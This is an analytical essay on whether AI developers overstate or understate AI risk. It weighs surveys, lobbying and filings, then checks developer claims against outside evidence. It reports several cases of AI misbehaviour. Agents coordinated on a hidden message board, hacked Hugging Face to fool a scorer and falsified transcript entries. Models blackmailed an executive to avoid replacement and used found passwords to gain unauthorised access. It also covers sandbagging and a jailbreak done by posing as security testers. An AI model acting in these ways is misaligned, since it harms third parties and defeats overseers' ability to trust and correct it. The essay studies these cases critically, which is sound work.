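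People outside the companies could still have adopted their fears from them. Grace's first survey, in 2016, makes that less likely. The median respondent already gave a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction, when OpenAI was a small non-profit with no product and Anthropic did not exist. The survey questions differ too much to show how far concern has grown since, but some of it clearly predates the companies' products.

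The surveys may overrepresent people who worry about AI, since such people may be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it, and only about 15% of those invited replied to Grace's 2023 survey. Her project has also taken money from donors who worry about AI risk. The academics' independence from AI developers means they see less of the latest work. Senén Barro, who directs an AI research centre in Santiago de Compostela, said at the Spanish briefing that university research had fallen behind the leading edge for lack of public investment. He saw no basis for claiming that an existential risk was imminent, though he did worry about cybersecurity.

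Alexander overstates his evidence when he says that people at AI companies are no more likely than anyone else to raise the alarm, because he cites no figures comparing the two groups. His examples include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning. The third, LeCun, says he isn't worried. Hinton had only just left Google when he began to warn the public. The survey does establish that a researcher can hold these fears without being paid to, so we don't need a developer's commercial motive to explain them.

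Selection can also fill a company with alarmed people without anyone lying. Suppose 10% of AI researchers believe that AI will probably kill everyone soon, and that they are five times as likely as other researchers to join a laboratory founded on that worry. They will make up 36% of its staff. An outsider who hears a third of the staff express this belief may assume they saw something terrible inside, when they already held it before they joined. Some of them certainly do see alarming things there, but an outsider can't tell from the number of worried employees how much of their worry comes from what they saw.

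### What leaving costs

People who resign give up money, so their warnings are harder to attribute to greed. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. Alexander says this refusal could have cost him $2 million in equity. OpenAI dropped the threat to his equity after it became public. Coxon told Axios that he had left before any of his Anthropic shares vested and so had nothing to gain "by juicing up Anthropic's valuation."

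Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, adds details that make Coxon's sacrifice harder to measure. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, two months short of when his shares would begin to vest, and he still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. He could therefore still gain if frightening talk raises the value of every leading developer, or lose if it leads to strict regulation. Coxon also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but that racing would force companies to do so later. His resignation is therefore good evidence of what he believes, but weaker evidence of anything that happened inside the company.

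Former employees of AI developers come from the same group of people as those who stay, so their agreement with former colleagues is not independent confirmation. It does, however, rule out the explanation that employees repeat the warnings because they are paid to.

### Which laws did the developers want?

The capture charge is the easiest to test, because companies have to take positions on actual bills.

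| Law | What it asked of developers | Positions taken |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Duties for high-risk uses and for general-purpose models | OpenAI lobbied in 2022 to keep its general-purpose systems out of the high-risk class. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the voluntary code that accompanies the Act, and Meta refused |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Safety plans, a means of shutdown and liability, for models costing over $100 million to train | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic demanded changes, then said the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported it |
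| California SB 53 (2025) | Published safety frameworks and incident reports, with the heaviest duties for firms with revenue above $500 million | Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Similar duties | An Anthropic co-founder criticised an early version as too broad. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the version the governor signed |

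Most of the large companies opposed SB 1047, the strictest of the American bills, which had a cost threshold that exempted almost every start-up. If developers were using fear to obtain burdensome rules, the bill was an opportunity to get them. LeCun and Ng also opposed it, as did two of the companies whose executives LeCun had accused of seeking regulatory capture.

OpenAI comes closest to having called for regulation in public while lobbying against it. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for a new agency to license the most capable systems, which is what Stigler would expect of a market leader. A month later Time published documents showing that OpenAI had worked to weaken the European law. By May 2025 Altman was telling senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous". Brockman has since helped to fund a political committee that campaigned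 against the sponsor of the RAISE Act. If OpenAI had been intent on using licensing to capture its regulator, it would have kept asking for it.

Anthropic is harder to clear, because it did support some of these laws. In August 2026 Sacks said that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the American driver-licensing offices known for their long queues. Amodei answered that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies "while *advantaging* smaller competitors", and pointed to exemptions based on revenue or training costs. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reports the exchange. The exemptions in SB 53 are real, and they are a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wants to crush start-ups, but a weaker one to concerns about open models. If a rule made developers answer for their models after release, a company that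 keeps its weights on its own servers could perhaps tolerate it, while one that gives its weights away could find it impossible to comply. Amodei says he favours rules that leave room for open models, which can be checked against the text of the rules he supports.

Anthropic's record better fits another suspicion, that it supports weak laws to head off stronger ones. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, notes that the company opposed SB 1047 and then endorsed the "far weaker" SB 53, though this account omits Anthropic's later, warmer letter about SB 1047. A company that already publishes a safety framework loses little when the law requires one, and a weak law may take the place of a stronger one. A company seeking this kind of regulatory capture would have no need to exaggerate the danger and would do better to describe it as manageable.

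### Do customers and investors pay for danger?

Developers promise convenience in their paid advertising to the general public. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. Some advertised help with organising book clubs and writing children's fan letters. Serazio still counts the doomsday warnings as part of the pitch, "intentional or not", but the companies have evidently not concluded that fear sells subscriptions. The claim that warnings serve as advertising is more plausible for cybersecurity, where the dangerous ability is also the product. A bank that wants to find flaws in its software has good reason to buy the model that is best at finding them.

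Whether talk of danger helps AI developers raise money from investors has changed over time. It helped attract some of the earliest funding. Elon Musk helped to fund OpenAI in 2015 because he feared what others would do with AI, and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype founder and longtime donor to efforts to reduce existential risk, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. These backers already shared the founders' fears and would not have funded a company that dismissed the danger. Investors can therefore reward sincere belief, and the believers they fund then become the industry's leading voices.

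Anthropic's prospectus is the best evidence of what the company thought ordinary shareholders wanted to hear. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counts 69,800 words of risk factors, against 15,600 in Meta's, and they include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But Mowshowitz (2026), who takes extinction seriously, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company played the danger down "quite a lot", mentioning existential risk briefly and treating the difficulty of controlling AI as a mostly ordinary problem. The two readings differ because the prospectus is extraordinary compared with other companies' filings but mild compared with Amodei's own estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity, reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Lawyers also have a reason to list every conceivable risk,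 since a company that has warned its shareholders is harder to sue. If Anthropic believed that danger attracts investors, the prospectus was its best opportunity to say more about it, and it did not.

The investor Gavin Baker thinks the warnings are bad for business. According to Kahn, he complained in August that Amodei was feeding public hostility to AI and making life difficult for AI companies. Baker was speaking on the podcast that Sacks co-hosts, and Sacks repeated in the same conversation that the warnings served Anthropic's interests. Both could be right if fear shrinks the whole market but gives Anthropic a larger share of it.

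On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, and the company's shares rose by about 7% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). At the company's May valuation, 7% is about $68 billion. Six weeks of revenue at the third quarter's rate is under $8 billion, and the delay puts only a small part of that at risk because the existing models stay on sale. On those figures, the announcement was not a sacrifice, so the developers' defenders cannot cite it as a costly signal of danger.

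One morning's trading is not enough to show whether the announcement caused the rise. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way for AI to defeat encryption. Investors may have been buying because of those rumours, or because they liked the prospect of fewer accidents.

Other harms to developers are less ambiguous. OpenAI stopped parts of its training for two weeks after the July break-in, and in August some of its largest runs were still on hold. US export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models in June. In its prospectus, the company also warned of "political backlash" over its safety views (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but that dispute followed from the company's refusal to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance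 or fully autonomous weapons, and would have happened without any warnings about extinction.

### Does extinction crowd out everything else?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the charge that talk of existential risk distracts people from AI's immediate harms. In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025, they showed people headlines about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants still rated the immediate harms as more pressing. Lawmakers with limited time may still neglect one danger for another, which the experiments did not test.

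Amodei does not seem to be trying to change the subject either. In 2025 he predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years, and his September essay lists cyberattacks and economic disruption alongside loss of control. He has said less about complaints that would cost Anthropic money directly, such as those about its use of copyrighted books. His record is therefore still consistent with a weaker form of the charge, that developers prefer to discuss harms for which nobody can yet make them pay.

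### Reasons to understate

A developer that admits its model is unsafe may have to delay it, lose customers or pay damages. Anyone selling a product has similar reasons to play down its dangers, and much of the AI industry does so. In 2016, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips used for AI and has perhaps gained more than any other from the boom, told the New Yorker in 2023 that AI works no differently from a microwave. If fear increased sales, Huang would have as much reason as anyone to spread it.

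Altman's tone also softened as his company grew. In 2015 he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity, but his September 2024 essay about the coming "Intelligence Age" did not mention extinction. He may have changed his mind because of the evidence, though the change also suited a company that was courting investors and governments. A critic who attributes the early warnings to self-interest has to explain why self-interest later produced reassurance.

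OpenAI's old exit agreements are further evidence that AI developers don't gain by overstating the danger of their products. OpenAI used the agreements to threaten departing employees' equity if they criticised the company. It would have had little reason to do this if it profited whenever its staff called AI dangerous.

Competition adds to the pressure. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it achieved recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. A month later, Amodei asked lawmakers to limit this practice by requiring a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day wait itself. Comparing the two figures gives a rough idea of how much caution the company thinks it can exercise alone.

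AI developers have the most reason to exaggerate general, distant dangers and to play down specific defects in their own products. A warning that AI in general may be catastrophic some years from now makes the company building it look important, without obliging it to act or giving anyone grounds to sue. A finding that a particular model on sale today did something dangerous can stop a release and be used later in court.

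Anthropic's prospectus contains an example of the second kind. According to Mills, the company disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One had used a password it found to become an administrator, changed settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic added that it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. The admission should keep nearly all its weight because it hurts the company, but the reassurance should be discounted much more, since it protects the company and rests on Anthropic's own investigation.

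## Have developers' claims held up when outsiders checked them?

Outsiders have now checked enough of developers' claims to begin a track record, and it helps to separate factual disputes from interpretive ones. A factual dispute is about what happened, such as how many AI agents took part in an attack, and someone with the right records can settle it. In an interpretive dispute, both sides accept the same records but disagree about what they mean, such as whether a model that threatened an engineer was trying to survive. Access to more records may not help resolve that kind of dispute.

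### The model OpenAI held back in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote passable English, and withheld the full version because it feared malicious uses such as fake news. It released a version about a twelfth of the size and called the decision an experiment. Some AI researchers suspected that withholding the full model was a publicity stunt.

OpenAI had published enough about how it built GPT-2 for others to copy the method. In August 2019 two researchers from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

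OpenAI's claim that GPT-2 could write convincing text held up. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people rated the credibility of the full model's articles 6.9 out of 10. But they gave 6.7 to a version half the size, which OpenAI had already released, so by the autumn withholding the largest model protected very little. The warning about misuse is harder to judge, because OpenAI had said misuse was possible, not that it was imminent, and the staged release may have prevented some. Still, the company treated the full model as more dangerous than it turned out to be in the short run.

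### An espionage campaign that one company saw

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation against roughly 30 companies and government agencies, which Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators persuaded Claude to help by posing as security staff running defensive tests. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions and estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work.

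Nobody outside the company has publicly confirmed this account. Anthropic said it had notified the authorities and affected organisations, but it did not name the victims or publish indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders look for the same attacker. CyberScoop reports that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected to the lack of indicators and said the techniques were all off-the-shelf. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant who called the report "90% Flex 10% Value." Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, found that some experts urged immediate investment in defence while others were unsure what the AI had done.

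The attribution to China is no easier to check. SC Media pointed out that Anthropic had not explained its method and that no government intelligence agency had publicly backed the conclusion. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking campaigns, lists the operation as the work of a "likely China nexus" group. But the entry repeats Anthropic's list of Claude's activities almost word for word, so it adds little independent support.

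The 80–90% figure depends on what counts as work. In Anthropic's two worked examples, people spent between 2 and 20 minutes reviewing and approving what Claude had taken between one and six hours to do. By time, the human share was at most about 14%. But in those minutes people decided to attack and chose what to steal, and that share excludes the effort of building the framework that ran Claude. Readers who agree on these facts could still disagree about whether this was an attack by AI or by people with very fast tools.

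Anthropic got one fact wrong. Its announcement first said the attack made thousands of requests per second, which the company corrected the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second. But it also volunteered that Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, including login details that didn't work. A company interested only in advertising Claude's power would have left that out.

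### What Mythos could do

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it claimed the model was far better than earlier ones at finding flaws in software and turning them into working attacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran its own tests on Mythos. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level security puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

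AISI had also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which it estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A month later, a newer version finished in six of ten attempts, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). Ten attempts are too few to say much about that improvement, because three successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. The newer version also completed a second network that no earlier model had completed, which is better evidence of progress.

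Some of the alarm about Mythos goes beyond what these tests support. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for triggering security alerts, so AISI would not say whether Mythos could break into a well-defended system.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen sets of tests in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Most of them measure the ability to exploit flaws. Epoch AI put Mythos about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. This check is not wholly independent, because some of the scores came from developers, including Anthropic. Sceptics had argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was just as good. Epoch AI found that part of the disagreement arose because some tests had used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos.

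Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding flaws. Twenty-one large organisations published 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the organisations may have searched harder. The start-up AISLE said that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

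### How many of the flaws were real?

In May, Anthropic opened a public ledger of flaws found in open-source software through Project Glasswing, the programme that gave selected organisations access to Mythos. The ledger made it easier to check the claim that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives the harshest count. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) breaks that count down as follows.

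| Findings on 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| All findings claimed | 37,966 |
| Listed in the ledger | 7,349 |
| – reported to the software's maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| – duplicates | 1,654 |
| – withdrawn | 419 |
| – marked fixed | 217 |
| – not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |

The 217 fixes are 0.57% of the total (Poireault gives "less than 0.5%"). VulnCheck analyst Patrick Garrity called the result "a staggering failure". The number of fixes is a useful measure of how much safer Glasswing has made open-source software, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the flaws are real, because maintainers can't fix flaws nobody has told them about, and Anthropic had not yet listed four-fifths of its findings.

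Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's count with Anthropic's own dashboard. The individual figures were right, but the ledger marked only 217 findings as fixed, while maintainers had published fixes for 629. That was about 12% of the 5,087 findings Anthropic had reported to them. Both counters have an interest in the subject, since VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and Cornelißen runs a competing scanner, but this hardly matters here because anyone can look up the numbers.

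According to Cornelißen, Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its findings are genuine covers only the 6,376 findings that outside security firms had reviewed, and it counts duplicates as genuine. That leaves about 6,000 findings. Claude also overrated their severity. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while the maintainers of the same software gave those ratings to 51.3%. Removing duplicates at the ledger's rate of 23% and applying the maintainers' share to the rest leaves about 2,400 serious flaws. The claim of "thousands" therefore holds, though narrowly, and the number would be lower if maintainers had dealt with the worst flaws first.

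Some maintainers had a much poorer experience. The curl project, whose widely used data-transfer code is among the most heavily audited in the world, rejected 19 of 34 reports, confirmed six as minor, and had yet to decide on nine. These results do not refute the 94.2% figure, because Anthropic's new scanner leaves maintainers to do the checking that outside firms did before, so volunteers now have to weed out Claude's mistakes.

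VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and concluded that "the danger narrative isn't adding up". The low count is weak evidence for that conclusion, because attackers will rarely exploit flaws that defenders find and repair first, even if the model that found them would be dangerous in other hands.

The largest claim, and the hardest to check, is the count of at least 129,000 verified flaws across all of Glasswing, reported in The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Outsiders cannot count the flaws that partner companies find and quietly repair in their own software, because the ledger leaves them out.

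### What OpenAI first said about the July break-in

In late July 2026 OpenAI agreed to let METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research worked on OpenAI's premises for six days between then and mid-August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning, and on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged.

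The investigation confirmed OpenAI's central admission that its own models had carried out the attack, but several other parts of the company's first account had not held up by the end of August. In its 21 July post, OpenAI (2026) named two models but did not give the number of agents. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had been communicating on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many people had pictured one or two agents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

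OpenAI had also said that the models broke in to get the answers to a test. METR found that the agents could already produce answers, and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They expected the scorer to check how they had reached their answers, and attacked another company to get around that check, which OpenAI had never switched on.

The most misleading claim was OpenAI's statement that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the sequence of events. The day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected. An internal alert did not go off until 19 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. The July statement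 described the alert accurately but omitted that OpenAI had missed the attack for a week.

OpenAI said on 28 July that it had found no other activity as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents had also breached OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring. Whether this contradicts OpenAI's statement depends on whether the company was referring only to outside victims.

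Each of these corrections made OpenAI look worse. That is consistent with a company playing down its own failures, but first accounts of complicated incidents are often incomplete, and OpenAI had called its findings preliminary. This explains the correction to the number of agents, which took weeks of analysis to establish, but not the correction to how OpenAI learned of the attack, which the company already knew when it wrote the July post.

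METR's findings have limits. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, which excluded the agents' use of similar message boards since May. The questions it agreed on with METR did not cover how well its safeguards worked. The investigators began with about 285 transcripts and substantially revised their report after OpenAI supplied more. They could not read all the material themselves, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, read most of it. They could not rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the transcripts contained small entries that agents had falsified.

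One of OpenAI's claims remains unverified. OpenAI (2026) said in its August technical report that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack. METR thought these safeguards would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but had no mandate to test this.

### From behaviour to intentions

Anthropic's blackmail test shows how a result can be sound while its meaning is disputed. In 2025 the company reported that Claude Opus 4, playing an email assistant at a fictional firm, had threatened to reveal an executive's affair to avoid being replaced. The researchers had written the scenario to leave it few other options. When they tried a version on 16 models from several developers, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each resorted to blackmail in 96% of trials.

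Anthropic published the code, so others could repeat the test. The researcher Francesca Gomez ran the scenario 66,600 times across ten models. Without added safeguards, the models blackmailed the executive about 39% of the time. Giving them a channel for raising concerns, with a guaranteed pause and an independent review, cut the rate to about 1%.

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at AISI compared research on AI scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The psychologist Herbert Terrace at first believed that a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky was forming sentences in sign language, but when he studied the videotapes, he saw that Nim was mostly imitating his teachers or responding to their prompts. Summerfield and colleagues argued that researchers studying scheming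 also rely on striking anecdotes, often omit control conditions and too readily attribute human motives to models. They observed that many of these researchers belong to a small community that already expects AI to be dangerous, though they did not deny that scheming could become a threat.

The blackmail study did include a control, which provides a partial answer. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone. So the models were responding to the pressure in the scenario, and finding the compromising emails was not enough to cause blackmail. That still doesn't show that Claude wanted to survive. A model trained on a lot of fiction might continue a story about an affair and a looming shutdown as a novelist would.

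Claude blackmailed the executive in 55% of runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in under 7% of runs where it stated that it was in a test. This counts against the idea that it was playing along with an obvious fiction. But the comparison relies on taking the model's statements about its own beliefs at face value, which is part of what the critics object to.

The dispute over why an AI agent leaks a firm's secrets matters for predicting what a model will do in other situations, though for some purposes it doesn't need to be settled, because the firm suffers the same loss either way. A model that had adopted survival as a goal would resist shutdown in situations nobody has tested, while one that was copying a familiar plot would stop resisting when the plot changed. Researchers could try to tell these apart by changing the story while keeping the threat of shutdown.

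The July break-in raises the same difficulty. Forlini reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board came from the hardest 22%, so a hard task was about 47 times as likely to come up as an easier one. This supports OpenAI's view that impossible tasks drove the cheating, without requiring a judgement about what the agents wanted. METR's statement that agents joined the attack partly to help their "peers" rests on weaker evidence, because it relies on another AI model's selection and summary of the agents' written reasoning. METR warned that those summaries might portray the agents too favourably or exaggerate how well they worked together.

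### A reassurance under review

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. The company argued that a model would need two abilities to do so, the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation, and that tests showed Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

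For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues spent about four person-months reviewing the published argument. They had little contact with DeepMind and did not test the model themselves. For each claim, they asked whether DeepMind's results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false, which is the comparison a likelihood ratio expresses. They answered in words because they thought numbers would be too subjective.

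Outside reviewers found moderate support for the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show stealth on DeepMind's tasks. They found only weak support for the more important claim that the model lacks this ability in actual use. They reached the same two conclusions about situational awareness. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. It had also not defined "severe harm" or made clear who inside Google would use the model.

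The reviewers also disputed the premise about stealth. In 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike security update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because of a software error. In both cases, one bad change got past ordinary controls though no one had hidden it.

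These examples are less decisive than they look. Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both cases were also accidents, and DeepMind could reply that a saboteur, unlike an honest engineer, has something to hide. The reviewers' best answer would be that a harmful change can look exactly like an honest mistake. If so, getting a harmful change approved would take little stealth.

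Barrett and colleagues say they set out to show the system was unsafe. They also judged the safety case by the standard for deciding whether to deploy a model, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to make such a decision. Their criticism therefore deserves a slight discount, while their praise for DeepMind's unusually explicit argument and its release of the tests deserves nearly full weight. They did not find that Gemini 2.5 Pro could scheme. DeepMind's reassurance may well be true, but the published evidence does not establish it.

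### The record so far

| Result | Claim | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | GPT-2 wrote text that people found credible | Survey by university researchers |
| Confirmed | Mythos was a leap in exploiting software flaws | Government tests with access to the model |
| Confirmed, narrowly | Mythos found thousands of serious flaws | Public ledger and outside reviewers |
| Confirmed | OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face | The victim's records and outside investigators |
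| Confirmed | Models resort to blackmail in a staged test | Repetition with published code |
| Exaggerated | The full GPT-2 was too risky to publish | No strong evidence of misuse after nine months |
| Exaggerated | The espionage campaign made thousands of requests per second | Anthropic's own correction |
| Exaggerated | Claude's ratings of how serious its findings were | Maintainers' ratings of the same flaws |
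| Understated | The scale of the July attack | Outside investigators with transcripts |
| Understated | How late OpenAI noticed the attack | OpenAI's own August report |
| Unresolved | A Chinese state group ran the espionage campaign, and Claude did 80–90% of the work | No outside access; no agreed measure of "work" |
| Unresolved | Glasswing has verified 129,000 flaws | Partners' records are private |
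| Unresolved | OpenAI's public safeguards would have caught the July attack | Outside the investigators' mandate |
| Unresolved | Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming | Outside review of the argument, without new tests |

This table can't show what percentage of developers' claims are exaggerated, because it lists famous cases, and most became famous because people doubted the developer. Suppose a company makes 100 claims and exaggerates ten of them. If outsiders investigate half of the exaggerated claims but only one in twenty of the others, just over half of the claims they investigate will be exaggerated.

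Developers' control over access can bias the sample the other way, because a company can open its records when it expects them to support its claims. The cases also come mostly from two companies and mostly concern computer security, where flaws and intrusions, unlike forecasts of extinction, leave evidence that others can examine. The sample also leaves out incidents that developers never mention. Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta did not disclose until the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that their own models had broken into real systems during testing.

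## Why do the United States and China doubt each other's findings about AI?

Chinese officials and state media tend to suspect that American warnings about AI are meant to keep China behind. American officials suspect that Chinese offers of cooperation are meant to gain time, influence or secrets. Each side can cite the other's public statements to support its suspicion, but most of those statements are about what the other government wants, which does not settle whether AI is dangerous.

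### The warning that came with chip controls

ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) quotes Amodei's September essay: "global pacing will require cooperation with China". In the same essay, he asked Washington to slow China down, partly by keeping US limits on sales of advanced chips. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) reports that he also asked it to block sales of chip-making equipment to China and crack down on Chinese firms that use foreign data centres remotely or train their models on the outputs of American models. China's computing power was already only about a seventh of America's.

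The foreign ministry complained only of fear-mongering and confrontation. Global Times went further, calling the essay "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and a "Cold War playbook" for AI. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) quotes a more measured objection from Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan University in Shanghai. Xin says AI governance should not become a tool for locking in an existing lead.

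Amodei's own words support much of this. Chen cites a Reuters report that he wanted democracies to slow down only as much as they could without American firms losing their lead over China, so a Chinese official doesn't have to guess at his motive.

But that motive explains the request for chip controls much better than it explains the warning. The controls were already in force, and Washington had adopted them without anyone needing to argue that AI might kill everyone. Someone who only wanted to keep them would probably not have asked American companies, including his own, to slow down too. So Beijing has good reason to discount the proposal heavily, but much less reason to discount the danger.

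### What Chinese media believe

Chinese outlets that reject the American remedy have repeated the American evidence with little skepticism. Chen's article, though hostile to Amodei, reports as fact that Claude models broke into four outside systems during tests. It also accepts OpenAI's statement that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cyberattack ability. A few days earlier, in a report that Cowhig (2026) translated into English, Global Times relayed three Anthropic researchers' fear that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Guancha summarised an essay in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that no laboratory had solved the problem of controlling such systems, and it treated his admission as candid and alarming.

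A Chinese official outlet can easily believe American accounts of American failures, because they help China's case. Zhong Yan (2026) did so in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who will take the blame if AI gets out of control?"), an article on the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. Zhong accepted OpenAI's account of the July break-in, then blamed the American policy of leaving AI to the market. An editor might publish that argument without thinking AI especially dangerous.

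In August, Reuters reported a claim by Frontier Security, an American firm, that Moonshot's Kimi K3 could get round its safeguards and reach information outside its test. *How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI* (Gao and Huang, 2026), published in Global Times, cites the report as an example of coverage that attaches the word "security" to Chinese models. The newspaper had believed OpenAI's statement that American models had escaped, but it was suspicious when another American company said a Chinese model had done something similar. Part of this difference is reasonable, since OpenAI's statement went against its own interest and Frontier Security's did not. That doesn't settle whether Kimi K3 did what the firm described, but others can investigate now that Moonshot has released the model's weights.

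Some Chinese doubt is a worry about knowledge bias and has little to do with motives. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, interviewed in Thompson's *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), says that Americans fit each incident into a story about approaching human-level AI, and that China's leaders judge new evidence "without the conclusion in mind." He says the American safety researchers have leaned towards their conclusion for a long time, but he does not say they are wrong.

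Readers in the two countries may also disagree about what a loss of control would lead to. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes how Beijing might respond to a rogue AI by pulling the plug, blacking out the internet and detaining those responsible. Someone who expects that to work will not worry much about an escaped model, even if they trust the report. China's spy chief, Chen Yixin, also ranks the dangers differently. Martin's *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that the first of Chen's six risks was the threat to China's "political security", including rumours fabricated at little cost. Chen did not allege that anyone had used the American models he named against China.

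China also has its own evidence of AI's dangers, so an official who has dealt with incidents at Chinese firms has reason to believe in them without trusting Americans. Alibaba disclosed that one of its coding agents had mined cryptocurrency without being asked, and in March 2026 the government warned that a popular AI agent was leaking data and barred state workers from using it. Xue Lan, who heads the state's expert committee on AI, said that models should not improve themselves continuously without human involvement. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers were already preparing for some of the risks Anthropic's researchers described.

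### What Washington suspects

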